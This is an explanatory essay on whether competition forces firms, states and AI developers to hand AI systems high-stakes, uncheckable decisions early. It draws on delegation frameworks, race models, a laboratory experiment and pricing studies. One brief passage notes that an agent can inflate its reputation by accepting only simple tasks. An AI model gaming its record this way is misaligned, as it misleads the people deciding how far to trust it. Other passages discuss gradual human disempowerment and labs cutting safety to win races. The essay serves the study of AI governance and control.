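# Competitive pressure to give AI high-value decisions that nobody can check

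## The cautious order of delegation and the argument that competition breaks it

Companies, governments and armed forces now let some artificial intelligence (AI) systems make decisions. A common proposal in AI governance is to start with small decisions that people can check and correct, and to leave the largest and least checkable until last. Whether competing organisations can keep to this order is disputed. If one handed over its biggest decisions early and benefited, its more careful rivals might feel they had to follow.

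A retailer might have to decide whether to refund a customer $40 for a broken kettle and which of two smaller competitors to buy. These decisions differ in their stakes, verifiability and reversibility. The stakes are the harm a wrong decision would cause: $40 for the refund, and perhaps several years' profit and many jobs for the takeover. Verifiability is how easily and cheaply someone can judge whether a decision was good. A clerk can check the refund against the receipt and the returns policy in a minute. The takeover may take years to show results, the state of the economy will blur them, and the retailer will never see how the other purchase would have gone. Reversibility is how far anyone can undo a decision. The retailer can pay a refund it wrongly refused, but it cannot easily separate two companies after merging their staff, stock and debts.

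OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, meaning software that uses a language model to carry out a series of steps on a user's behalf. OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool an agent can use as low, medium or high risk, based partly on whether its actions are reversible and how much money they involve. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* reports that OpenAI also wants agents to pass high-risk decisions, including large refunds, to a person. The size of a refund can therefore determine whether an agent or a person approves it.

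How much verifiability matters depends on whether a decision can be reversed. A retailer can accept a choice that takes a year to judge if it can still change course after that year. The hard cases are unverifiable decisions, whose quality nobody can judge with acceptable effort or expense before it is too late to change them. Many of these are also strategic, meaning that they set the direction of a whole organisation or state, as a merger, a war plan or a research programme does. Others are not strategic. A bank that turns down a small loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, but no single small loan sets the bank's direction.

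### Delegation and advice

Delegation means giving an AI system the authority to decide, so that its choice takes effect without a person's approval. The retailer delegates if its software pays the $40 itself. In advisory use, the AI makes a recommendation that a person can accept or refuse, as when the software ranks the two takeover targets and the board then votes.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the distinction matters because permission to act directly removes a chance to catch a mistake beforehand. But the distinction is harder to apply than it looks because, according to the same paper, a review counts only if the reviewer has adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. A director who signs a takeover memo without any of these gives only nominal approval.

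*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on a 1997 distinction by the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, the official right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. An AI system that chooses which takeover targets the board sees, and how to describe the trade-offs between them, can gain real authority while the board keeps its vote. Board minutes may therefore not show an outsider whether a firm has delegated its strategy.

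### The cautious order and the reason for it

The cautious order is to delegate low-stakes, checkable and reversible decisions first, and high-stakes, unverifiable and irreversible ones last. The retailer would start with small refunds, then larger ones and perhaps stock orders, and would delegate decisions about takeovers last, if at all.

A firm needs evidence before it can trust software with a decision, and that evidence is easy to gather where errors show quickly and people can undo them. After ten thousand refunds, a retailer knows roughly how often the software errs and in whose favour, and the mistakes have cost it little. No firm will make ten thousand takeovers, so it would have to judge the software on a handful, each expensive and open to argument about what went wrong.

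*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, applies this reasoning in proposed rules for how people and AI agents should hand tasks to AI agents. It describes tasks along eleven dimensions, including criticality (how much is at stake), verifiability and reversibility. When a result can be checked easily and exactly, as with a mathematical proof, the delegating party does not need to trust the agent. Open-ended research is hard to check, so it requires either a highly trusted agent or labour-intensive oversight. Drafting an email is reversible and needs only light control, while sending it, executing a trade or deleting a database needs strict control.

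Their central rule, which they call contract-first decomposition, allows delegation only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system should keep splitting it into smaller tasks until each one can be verified with an available check. In the takeover, an agent could add up the target's debts, list its leases and count the shops that overlap, and the retailer could check each result. But splitting does not make the decision whether to buy checkable, so the rule, followed strictly, leaves that decision with people.

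Tomašev and colleagues would let the system reassign a task after a reversible failure, but would require it to stop at once or call in a person after an irreversible failure in a critical task. They would give agents standing permission for routine, low-stakes work. In fields such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, agents would get access only for the task in hand and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. Agents with a good record would earn more freedom, and those without one would face caps on the value of their transactions and mandatory oversight.

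Tomašev and colleagues identify part of the problem with that last step, which is that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing a single score with separate credentials for separate skills, which other parties would issue and sign. That helps when somebody can test the skill. Nobody has such a test for takeovers, so a long and honest record on refunds may give the board very little evidence of how well an agent would judge one. The cautious order therefore gives a good reason to trust AI with the early steps but a much weaker reason to trust it with the last.

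*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) proposes a similar limit for financial firms. It argues that a firm's capacity to verify sets an "authority ceiling", so as the technology improves, the autonomy the firm can defend levels off, and it levels off lower for higher-stakes tasks. Checking also makes the firm slower and less flexible. The paper further proposes that a firm running highly autonomous systems without serious human review loses some of its ability to review. These propositions are theoretical, but if the last one is right, a retailer that delegates its refunds and then its stock orders may have fewer people able to judge a takeover by the time it considers delegating that decision.

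### The case that competition breaks the order

The discussion so far concerns one organisation choosing for itself. The best-known account of how competition affects such choices is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It describes how people could slowly lose influence over economies, cultures and states without a sudden leap in AI ability or AI systems conspiring against them. It argues that societies have served people tolerably well largely because they needed people's labour and thought, and that this need weakens once AI can replace both.

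Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push decision-makers at all levels to reduce human involvement, and expect those who resist to be replaced by those who do not. They reason that AI will eventually make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, so a company that insists on strict human oversight would be at a significant disadvantage and might become uncompetitive. They expect rivalry between states to create similar pressure, with particularly strong incentives for states to move early in military applications, economic planning and diplomatic strategy.

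Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes avoiding deference to AI on more and more decisions, including strategic ones, as "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible". Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, the text of a Harvard lecture by an OpenAI employee, imagines a company where people only slow the business down, so its managers have a powerful incentive to hand control to AI. Each decision to delegate can be sensible on its own, but together these decisions give away people's authority over much of civilisation. The lecturer rejects this outcome and objects most to the belief that it is inevitable.

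Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and historical comparison. They propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, but they do not measure how large the disadvantage of keeping people in charge would be. Their claim is also broader than the one at issue here. Pressure to remove people from every kind of decision could make a firm move through the cautious order faster without changing it, so that it still delegates refunds first and takeovers last. The order breaks only if the reward for delegating takeovers is large enough that firms delegate them early, before anyone has good grounds for trust.

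That narrower argument concerns an early delegator, the party that delegates unverifiable decisions before its rivals do, and a holdout, the party that keeps to the cautious order meanwhile. It has five premises:

1. Delegating unverifiable decisions early brings an edge over rivals.
2. The edge needs authority; advice alone does not deliver it.
3. The edge lasts long enough to matter.
4. The harms do not deter the party that delegates.
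5. Nothing forces rivals to wait.

If all five premises hold, an organisation that holds out against delegating loses ground until it delegates too or goes under, and the cautious order survives only among organisations without serious rivals. The argument needs all five, so it is weaker if any one is false, but the consequences differ a good deal depending on which one.

If AI chooses takeovers no better than boards do, or the gains are too small to notice, a retailer loses nothing by keeping to the cautious order, and self-interest is enough to hold it there. But if nobody can grade a takeover in time, rivals will have to guess whether AI chooses better from share prices, sales figures and the claims of whoever sold the software. A mistaken belief that it does could set off a rush just as a real advantage would, and the rush would last until the results disappointed.

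If AI gives a real advantage but its advice is enough to capture it, an organisation that refuses to delegate can buy the same system, read the same recommendations and keep the final decision. Competition would then spread the use of AI without spreading delegation. Advice may even be better than delegation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites 2020 work by Athey and colleagues showing that workers may stop gathering useful information when an AI frequently decides for them. An organisation can therefore do best by leaving the decision to people even where the AI predicts better. The premise that organisations must give AI authority to gain its advantage assumes instead that waiting for people, or letting them overrule the AI, loses much of that advantage.

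A company that delegates late can recover if the early delegator's advantage is short-lived. It can learn from the early delegator's mistakes, copy what works and delegate on better evidence, having lost perhaps a year of profit. It has no such chance if the advantage lasts. AI developers are the group most often said to face a lasting advantage. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report that these companies expect an early advantage to compound into a durable lead, though decision-making is still the function they have handed over least.

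The premise about harm depends on who suffers it. Harm that falls on the party that delegated is internalised, as when a bad takeover ruins the retailer's own shareholders. Harm that falls on suppliers, on towns where shops close or on a neighbouring country is externalised, and gives the delegating party much less reason to hold back. Even internalised harm may not deter a board that fears falling behind more than it fears a bad purchase. The premise fails if the delegator soon bears the harm, or the prospect of answering for it, in full. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes a hopeful case that this can happen. It argues that because a hospital has to answer to a patient, a bank to a regulator and a ministry to a parliament, such bodies can use AI in real decisions only as fast as they can defend those decisions afterwards. A supplier who can show who checked the system, who could have stopped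 it and who owns the outcome should therefore sell more, and early delegators who are unaccountable would lose out. The paper concedes that this depends on buyers, insurers and owners asking those questions, and that if they do not, only the law will put competitors on equal terms.

The remaining option is restraint imposed from outside. A human-decision rule is a law, treaty or policy requiring that a person make or approve a given kind of decision. If every rival obeys such a rule, being cautious no longer puts anyone at a disadvantage. Tomašev and colleagues call for something similar in markets where agents might skip expensive checks to win on price or speed. Their "safety floors" are verification steps that no agent may bypass in, for example, financial transactions. Information about rivals could also help. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race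 to deploy advanced AI as a mathematical game, in which reliable evidence that a rival is still far from deploying lets the leader wait.

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI authority to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and companies may hand authority to AI regardless of what the law formally requires. If one country forgoes the economic gains to keep its people in charge, the most powerful economies may end up in states whose populations have the least say, so the limits depend on international coordination. If they are right about the incentive, the argument's last premise depends on its first, because a rule that holds while the advantage from delegating is small may fail as that advantage grows.

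## When rivals' choices make waiting too costly: models of a race

The advantage needed to make firms abandon the cautious order depends partly on what their rivals do. A retailer may lose little by waiting while its rival also waits, but a great deal once the rival delegates. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, distinguishes these two situations. A small invented example shows why they call for different remedies.

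### Two firms and one decision

In this invented example, two retailers each choose whether to let an AI system decide on takeovers. Each earns 50 if both wait. If only one delegates, it gains an amount g from its advantage, and the other loses an amount l. Each delegation also costs the firm that delegates 5, say in purchases that go wrong, and costs each of the two firms 10, say by unsettling the lenders and suppliers they share. If both delegate, their advantages cancel out and each earns 25, which is 50 minus 15 from its own delegation and 10 from its rival's.

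If a firm's rival waits, delegating changes the firm's earnings by g − 15. If the rival delegates, the firm earns 25 by delegating too and 40 − l by waiting, so it earns more by delegating when l is more than 15. Neither comparison includes the 10 of harm to the rival.

| g | l | Lone delegator earns | Lone holdout earns | Each earns if both delegate | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 55 | 20 | 25 | Both delegate |
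| 10 | 30 | 45 | 10 | 25 | Both wait, or both delegate |
| 20 | 10 | 55 | 30 | 25 | One delegates, one waits |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 30 | 25 | Both wait |

When g and l are both 20, a firm earns more by delegating whether its rival delegates or waits. But if both delegate, each earns 25, whereas each would earn 50 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to wait don't help, because a firm that expects its rival to wait can still earn 55 by delegating. Waiting needs enforcement that changes the payoffs. Delegating earns exactly 5 more than waiting whatever the rival does, so a penalty of more than 5 would be enough if it were certain to be imposed.

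When g is 10 and l is 30, each firm does best by matching its rival, so it is stable for both to wait and also for both to delegate. A firm that waits while its rival delegates earns 10 instead of 25, a loss of 15. A firm that delegates while its rival waits loses only 5. A firm therefore does better on average by delegating if it thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that its rival will delegate. Two firms that would both prefer to wait could end up delegating because of a rumour.

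When g is 20 and l is 10, assurance makes matters worse, because a firm that is sure its rival will wait will go ahead to get the payoff of 55. The rival still waits and gets 30, because following would leave it with 25. Only one firm goes ahead, but keeping both waiting would again require enforcement.

If a firm's own cost exceeds both g and l, as it does when g and l are both 10, no firm delegates and no rule is needed. The claim that competition forces every firm to follow an early delegator therefore depends mainly on l, because a holdout must lose more by staying behind than by delegating.

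### Cutting safety to finish first

In the example, each firm chooses between two options. A race model is a mathematical game in which each player can move faster by accepting more risk, usually by degrees. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

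A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e, called enmity, runs from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. It plays much the same role as l in the two-firm example.

The teams' choices depend on what they know. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning is worth more than losing by e times the safety level. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n when there are n teams. The gain and the added risk balance at a safety level of μ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1.

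If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risk than strong ones, and a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1). If every team knows every capability, the leader needs only enough of a margin to stop the runner-up from trying to overtake it, so it sets its safety level at the capability gap between the top two teams divided by e. In both cases, the safety level is again capped at full safety.

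With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, their formulas give a zero chance of disaster when nobody knows any capability, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when all capabilities are public. Halving the enmity lowers the last two figures to 19% and 23%. With five teams and full enmity, the three figures are 60%, 67% and 67%.

Armstrong and colleagues find that information about capability generally raises the risk. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to skimp on precautions, and so does a leader that learns it has a close rival. But a leader that knows it is far ahead takes full precautions, and when capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than only their own. Adding teams can also lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely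 to be a weak team that skimped on precautions.

The risk always falls as μ rises. A retailer whose success depends mostly on its shops, prices and staff, for example, gains little by skipping the board's review of takeovers.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the same model to test a pledge under which the winner gives away part of any enormous profits it makes. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, so it affects the teams' choices as lower enmity would. If the winner pledges half its prize, and the teams regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, their formula cuts effective enmity by 37.5%. The pledge binds only once every competitor has signed, so no firm risks giving up profits alone. Two retailers that would each wait if the other did could likewise sign an agreement to wait that takes effect only once both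 have signed. This condition gets firms to sign, but it can't by itself make them keep their word, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal action against it.

### When both players gain from taking the risk

The two-firm example assumes that both firms delegating is always worse for them than both waiting, but delegation might make both firms more productive. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. Its players meet in pairs and race through a number of development rounds towards a large prize. A safe player pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed s, but loses everything with probability p. Conditionally safe players start safe and then copy their opponent's previous move. Players tend to imitate strategies that earn more,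 and the model tracks which strategies spread.

If the race is short, so that the prize is much larger than anything earned along the way, the results reduce to two thresholds for p. Two unsafe players share the prize s times as quickly as two safe ones but lose it with probability p, so the pair does better by playing safe when p is above 1 − 1/s. Safety spreads by imitation only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 comes from the way the prize is divided. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against another unsafe one, which adds up to one and a half prizes. A safe player gets half against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one, which adds up to half a prize, a third as much.

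With unsafe players moving at 1.5 times the safe speed, the thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, safe behaviour spreads without a rule. Between the two, the players would all be better off if everyone were safe, but they drift towards unsafe behaviour, so a rule would help them. Below 33%, they do better when all take the risk, so a rule requiring safety would leave them worse off. But Han and colleagues measure welfare as the players' average payoff, so a rule could still be worth having in that lowest range if the risk falls on people outside the race.

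In a short race, copying a rival's unsafe move doesn't change these thresholds, because an unsafe player gets ahead in the first round and an opponent who then matches its speed never catches up. In a long race, the prize is further off and each round's earnings matter more, so safe strategies usually win out, and players may even be more cautious than is good for them when the risk is small. Adding competitors widens the range of conditions in which players depart from what would be best for all of them, because at least one is more likely to be unsafe.

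The results so far assume that every player competes with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, reran the model on networks. Placing players on a grid, each with four neighbours, changed almost nothing. Unsafe behaviour fell across nearly all settings when a few players had many connections and most had few, a pattern often found among firms in real markets. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by acting on a minority of its members.

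### Rivals who can watch and respond

Real firms can change course when they see what a rival is doing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed of development at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public preparedness, advances at a steady pace slower than full speed. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk does not fall as the leader moves further past the threshold. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall by a smaller amount as its rival's capability rises.

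The two most important patterns of behaviour are racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, and pacing. Under pacing, firms that are level advance together along the threshold and run no risk. If one firm is ahead but not too far past the threshold, it slows down and lets the other catch up.

Whether racing or pacing can last depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, a single rate of disaster that measures how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and v the speed of the safety threshold, where full speed is 1. If the effective hazard is below (1 − v)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting pacing is not. If it is above (1 − v)α, pacing is stable and racing is not. Between these cutoffs, both are stable. For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and v is one half, both are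 stable when the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1.

There are two cutoffs because a firm loses less by slowing down with its rival than by slowing down alone. When both slow down, each gives up some growth but avoids some of the damage its rival's growth would have done, so its loss depends on α − β. A firm that slows down alone loses the full α.

Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more if they both race than if they both pace, even after allowing for the chance of disaster. They are therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither would want a rule to stop them. The case for a rule would rest on losses to other people, which the model leaves out. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took such losses into account.

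Between the cutoffs, the firms face an assurance problem. In one numerical example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and both firms would be better off if both paced. But a leader that slows down while its rival races on ends up with 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races from the start. That difference of only about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race if it expects its rival to keep racing.

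A threat can supply the missing assurance. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and if either stops, both race from then on. The threat is believable because racing is stable in this range. It works here, although copying failed in the short race of Han and colleagues, because this race has no finish line. A firm that breaks away gains only a small lead before its rival responds, and both then live with the danger for as long as the race goes on.

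A delay in seeing a rival's progress weakens the threat. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose progress stays hidden from others for a fixed period, so a firm can race unobserved and build a lead that its rival never closes. Where pacing depends on the threat, pacing collapses once the delay passes a certain length, even though both firms would still prefer to pace. The firms then need inspection or a penalty to back a promise that was enough when they could see each other's progress.

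This need not contradict the finding that information increases risk, because the two models concern different kinds of knowledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are before making a single, irreversible choice. In the newer model, firms learn how their rivals are behaving in time to respond. A disclosure rule could therefore help or hurt, depending on what it discloses and whether anyone can act on it.

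### How much of the haste comes from the contest

A firm may delegate early to beat its rivals or because its rivals bear some of the harm. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these motives for AI developers. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on advancing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. A lab that arrives earlier has better odds of a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the stakes of all three. When the labs race, the transition takes 18 months. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

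These numbers are scenario inputs and their consequences, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to. The model therefore shows what would follow if labs raced for these reasons, but it isn't evidence that real labs race. It can't show even that if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, because then no strength of contest makes the labs settle on the assumed share.

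How much each motive contributes depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first, so that speed no longer improves a lab's odds of the prize, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement a common rule would bring. If each lab is first made to count all the harm its own research adds, instead of just its third, the probability falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for the remaining 39% of the improvement. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe instead, that average is 44%, so the shared hazard accounts for more of the improvement than the contest does.

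The two-firm example shows why the order of removal matters so much. With g and l both at 20, removing the advantage stops both firms from delegating, because each still has its own cost of 15. Making each firm count the full 25 of harm also stops them, because 25 is more than 20. Both causes are necessary, so the whole effect is attributed to whichever one is removed first.

One cautious lab reduces the risk much less than a rule for every lab would. If one lab cuts its research to the jointly best level, the other two cut theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the rule would achieve. Labs also respond to extra safety work by speeding up, which offsets part of the benefit. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs increase their capability research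 from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. The White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, does not limit each lab's speed and so would not slow the race in this model.

These results come from a model in which each lab picks one research share and keeps it. The labs can't respond to each other over time, so the model leaves out the threat that lets the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back.

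### What people did in a laboratory race

The models assume that players respond to incentives in a calculated way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in a similar race. They recruited participants online, paired them and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Players could see each other's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was further ahead received 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split the prize.

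A player who won or tied could still lose all their earnings because of their unsafe choices. The probability of this was their share of unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum that varied between groups. The researchers preregistered two hypotheses before analysing the data. They expected people facing a maximum of 90% to play more safely than people facing 60%, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk to predict their choices. The results supported neither hypothesis. The researchers also added a group with a maximum of 10%, and participants in all three groups often made unsafe choices.

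The design may explain some of this. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, one unsafe choice adds a 10% chance of losing everything, but against an always-safe rival it turns a tie worth 50 into a win worth 100. Unsafe development also paid more in each round whatever the rival did, so it would have tempted people even without a prize.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not planned to test, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The clearest pattern was that people were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had done so in the previous round. The coefficients for this effect are 0.640 and 0.607 in the two fullest versions of the analysis. For someone who had just played safe and was level with their rival, the odds of an unsafe choice were therefore about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after a rival's unsafe move. People who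 were ahead seemed less inclined to take risks, but this result is statistically significant in only one of the two versions. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, therefore has weaker support than the effect of a rival's last move.

People in an assurance problem would be expected to follow a rival, but the experiment can't establish that participants faced one. The finding is exploratory, and the researchers warn against reading it as the causal effect of one move on the next, since each choice reflects the whole history of the race. Every participant also had a rival and the same incentive to outpace them. Without a group that played alone, the experiment can't show how much risk-taking the competition added.

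### From building AI to delegating decisions

These models concern how fast players build a technology, not whether they delegate decisions. But a firm that stops reviewing its AI's takeover decisions also accepts more risk for a competitive gain. Like the players in the models, it weighs the gain from leading and the loss from trailing against its own share of the harm. Its choice also depends on whether it can trust its rival to wait, and on how soon it would find out if the rival didn't.

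The finish line in race models fits ordinary companies less well. A retailer that misses one takeover can bid for another, and no single purchase wins the whole market. A game with no end, in which a rival can respond, probably describes such companies better than a race for one prize. The race model may fit AI developers better, if they are right that an early lead compounds.

Race models also assume that taking the risk makes a player faster, and participants in the experiment could read the exact advantage in their instructions. With takeovers, each firm can only guess at g and l and at its rival's guesses, which makes the assurance problem harder than it is in the models.

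Delegation is also harder for rivals to detect than a product release, because a board can keep its vote while its software in effect decides. Fudenberg and Koh treat the delay before a rival finds out as a fixed period, but it could be indefinite. This weakens the threat to respond, and a firm that has not delegated has no easy way to prove it.

In most of these models a disaster ruins every player, whereas a bad takeover mostly hurts the company that made it, which gives that company more reason to wait. Armed forces and AI developers may impose far more of the harm on others. Handing over decisions can also be hard to reverse. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down whenever they like, but a retailer that has dismissed the people who used to assess takeovers can't easily start deciding for itself again, even if its rival offers to do the same.

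The largest gap is that every model treats caution as a single variable, while the cautious order is a sequence of different decisions. To draw conclusions about the order, one has to compare the two firms separately for each kind of decision. Suppose delegating refunds gains a firm 3 and costs it 1, while delegating takeovers would cost the firm itself 15. If competition makes a lead worth 10, the firm would hurry through every step that costs it less than 10 but still leave takeovers to the board, unless trailing a rival would cost it more than 15.

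## Pressure from speed and pressure from better judgement

Companies may feel pressure to delegate decisions to AI because people take too long to decide (speed pressure) or because the AI seems to decide better, however much time people have (judgement pressure). For example, a retailer might let software decide on takeovers because a rival could otherwise buy the target before the retailer's board could meet, or because it believes the software picks better targets.

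A reason to delegate comes from speed if it would disappear once everyone involved, including rivals and attackers, had a week to decide and nothing got worse in the meantime. A reason that would remain probably comes from better judgement.

### Five decisions with a week to spare

| Decision | Reason to delegate that a week would remove | Reason that might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down a missile | The missile lands before a person can respond | Software may identify targets more reliably |
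| Blocking a cyber-attack | The intruder moves faster than the staff | Staff cannot read every alert |
| Setting prices | A rival can change its price first | Software may forecast demand better, and there are thousands of products |
| Agreeing a merger | Usually none | Software may pick better targets |
| Going to war | None, unless an attack seems to be under way | Software may predict the outcome better |

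Missile defence is a clear case of speed pressure. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s because some threats arrive too fast for people to respond. If officers had a week to respond to a missile, they could identify it and decide for themselves.

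People still approve some of these shots, but their approval can be nominal. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes how a US Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado aircraft as a missile during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The battery could not fire without an operator's approval, but the operator accepted the identification and approved the shot, which killed the crew. Army researchers concluded that Patriot operators had in effect ceded control to the machine.

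Cyber defence is less clear-cut. Scharre (2018) quotes General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, on "space and cyberspace where speed is of the essence". A week's pause would let analysts shut out one intruder themselves, but it wouldn't help them with ten thousand alerts. So part of the reason to automate is that people are expensive and few, and the same is true of pricing thousands of products. The shortage of people matters much less for strategic decisions, because a board that considers one takeover every few years can afford to have people study it.

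### What a rule to wait would cost

A rule that requires people to make the decisions costs firms different amounts under the two pressures. In the earlier example of two retailers, with g and l both at 20, a rule that made both wait would raise each firm's earnings from 25 to 50. They would lose no advantage by waiting together, because the advantage comes from being ahead of the other firm, as it usually does with speed. For example, if both firms can bid within an hour, neither reaches the target first.

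Now suppose the software also chooses better takeovers, so that a firm that delegates earns an extra 30 whatever its rival does. If both firms delegated, each would earn 55, and the same rule would cost each of them 5.

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that speed is relative in war. He compares armed forces that automate to keep up with each other to predators and prey that evolve to run faster. Each side speeds up, neither gains on the other, and both may end up worse off because they have less control over the fighting.

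Scharre also separates speed from the quality of decisions. Given the limits of AI in 2021, he expected people and machines together to decide best, and machines alone to decide fastest. He quotes Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, who asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if a rival's machines decided faster "even if they're bad". Speed pressure can therefore push a force to delegate decisions to AI even when people would make them better. Proof that people judge better would remove the pressure to delegate for better judgement, but a commander could still lose by deciding more slowly than the enemy.

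The need for speed doesn't always come from competitors, though. Engineers automate a nuclear reactor's emergency responses, for example. When the Three Mile Island plant failed in 1979, automatic systems shut down the turbines and the nuclear reaction within 13 seconds, while the operators took two hours and twenty minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open. No agreement to slow down could replace that automation. A navy also has to respond quickly to a missile already in flight. It can negotiate with the state that owns the missile, but a bank can't expect criminals who break into networks to agree to slow down. A joint slowdown works only if the parties whose speed creates the pressure take part in it.

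Better judgement is sometimes valuable only as an advantage over a rival. If two retailers' software spots the same underpriced takeover target, they will bid up its price, and much of the gain will go to the target's owners. Better battle plans may also cancel out if both sides have them. But if AI helped governments see that a war would go badly for them, both sides could gain by avoiding it. A ban on using that judgement would take away this benefit.

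### Retailers that change prices at different speeds

Ordinary business has a stranger exception, in which a slow firm gains from its rival's speed. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) studied online retailers whose software changes prices at different rates, using hourly prices for allergy drugs at five large US retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early on Sunday mornings. When a Sunday retailer changed a price, the fastest two responded with extra price changes over the next three days.

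The fastest retailer also had the lowest prices. The daily retailer charged about 10% more for the same products, and the Sunday retailers charged about 30% more. Brown and MacKay explain the pattern with a model in which two firms sell similar products. In their worked example, each firm has no costs, and the quantity it sells equals 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price.

If the firms change prices equally often, each does best by charging half the sum of 1 and its rival's price. Both do this only when they each charge 1, and each then sells 1 unit and earns 1.

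Suppose instead that the second firm can reprice halfway through the period, when half the customers have yet to buy. The first firm knows that if it cuts its price, its rival will cut too, so the cut will win fewer customers than it otherwise would. It also knows that if it raises its price, the rival will follow part of the way up. The first firm therefore raises its price to 1.2, and the second undercuts it at 1.1. The first firm sells 0.9 units and earns 1.08, while the second sells 1.1 units and earns 1.21, so both earn more than before.

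If the slow firm then bought equally fast software, both firms' prices and profits would fall back to 1, so it would lose 0.08 by catching up. In the terms of the earlier two-firm example, l is negative, because the holdout gains when its rival speeds up. The slow firm has no reason to follow, so the claim that competition forces every firm to speed up fails here.

Using figures fitted to the five retailers, Brown and MacKay estimate that differences in pricing technology raise average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with a market where all five set prices at the same moment. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), a law article MacKay co-wrote, treats these higher prices as a harm distinct from collusion, since the firms never agree to anything. A rule that put all retailers on the same pricing schedule would save customers money and reduce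 the retailers' profits.

The price data fit the model but don't prove it. Brown and MacKay find that shipping and distribution costs are not the main reason for the price gaps, but they accept that the slower retailers may have customers willing to pay more.

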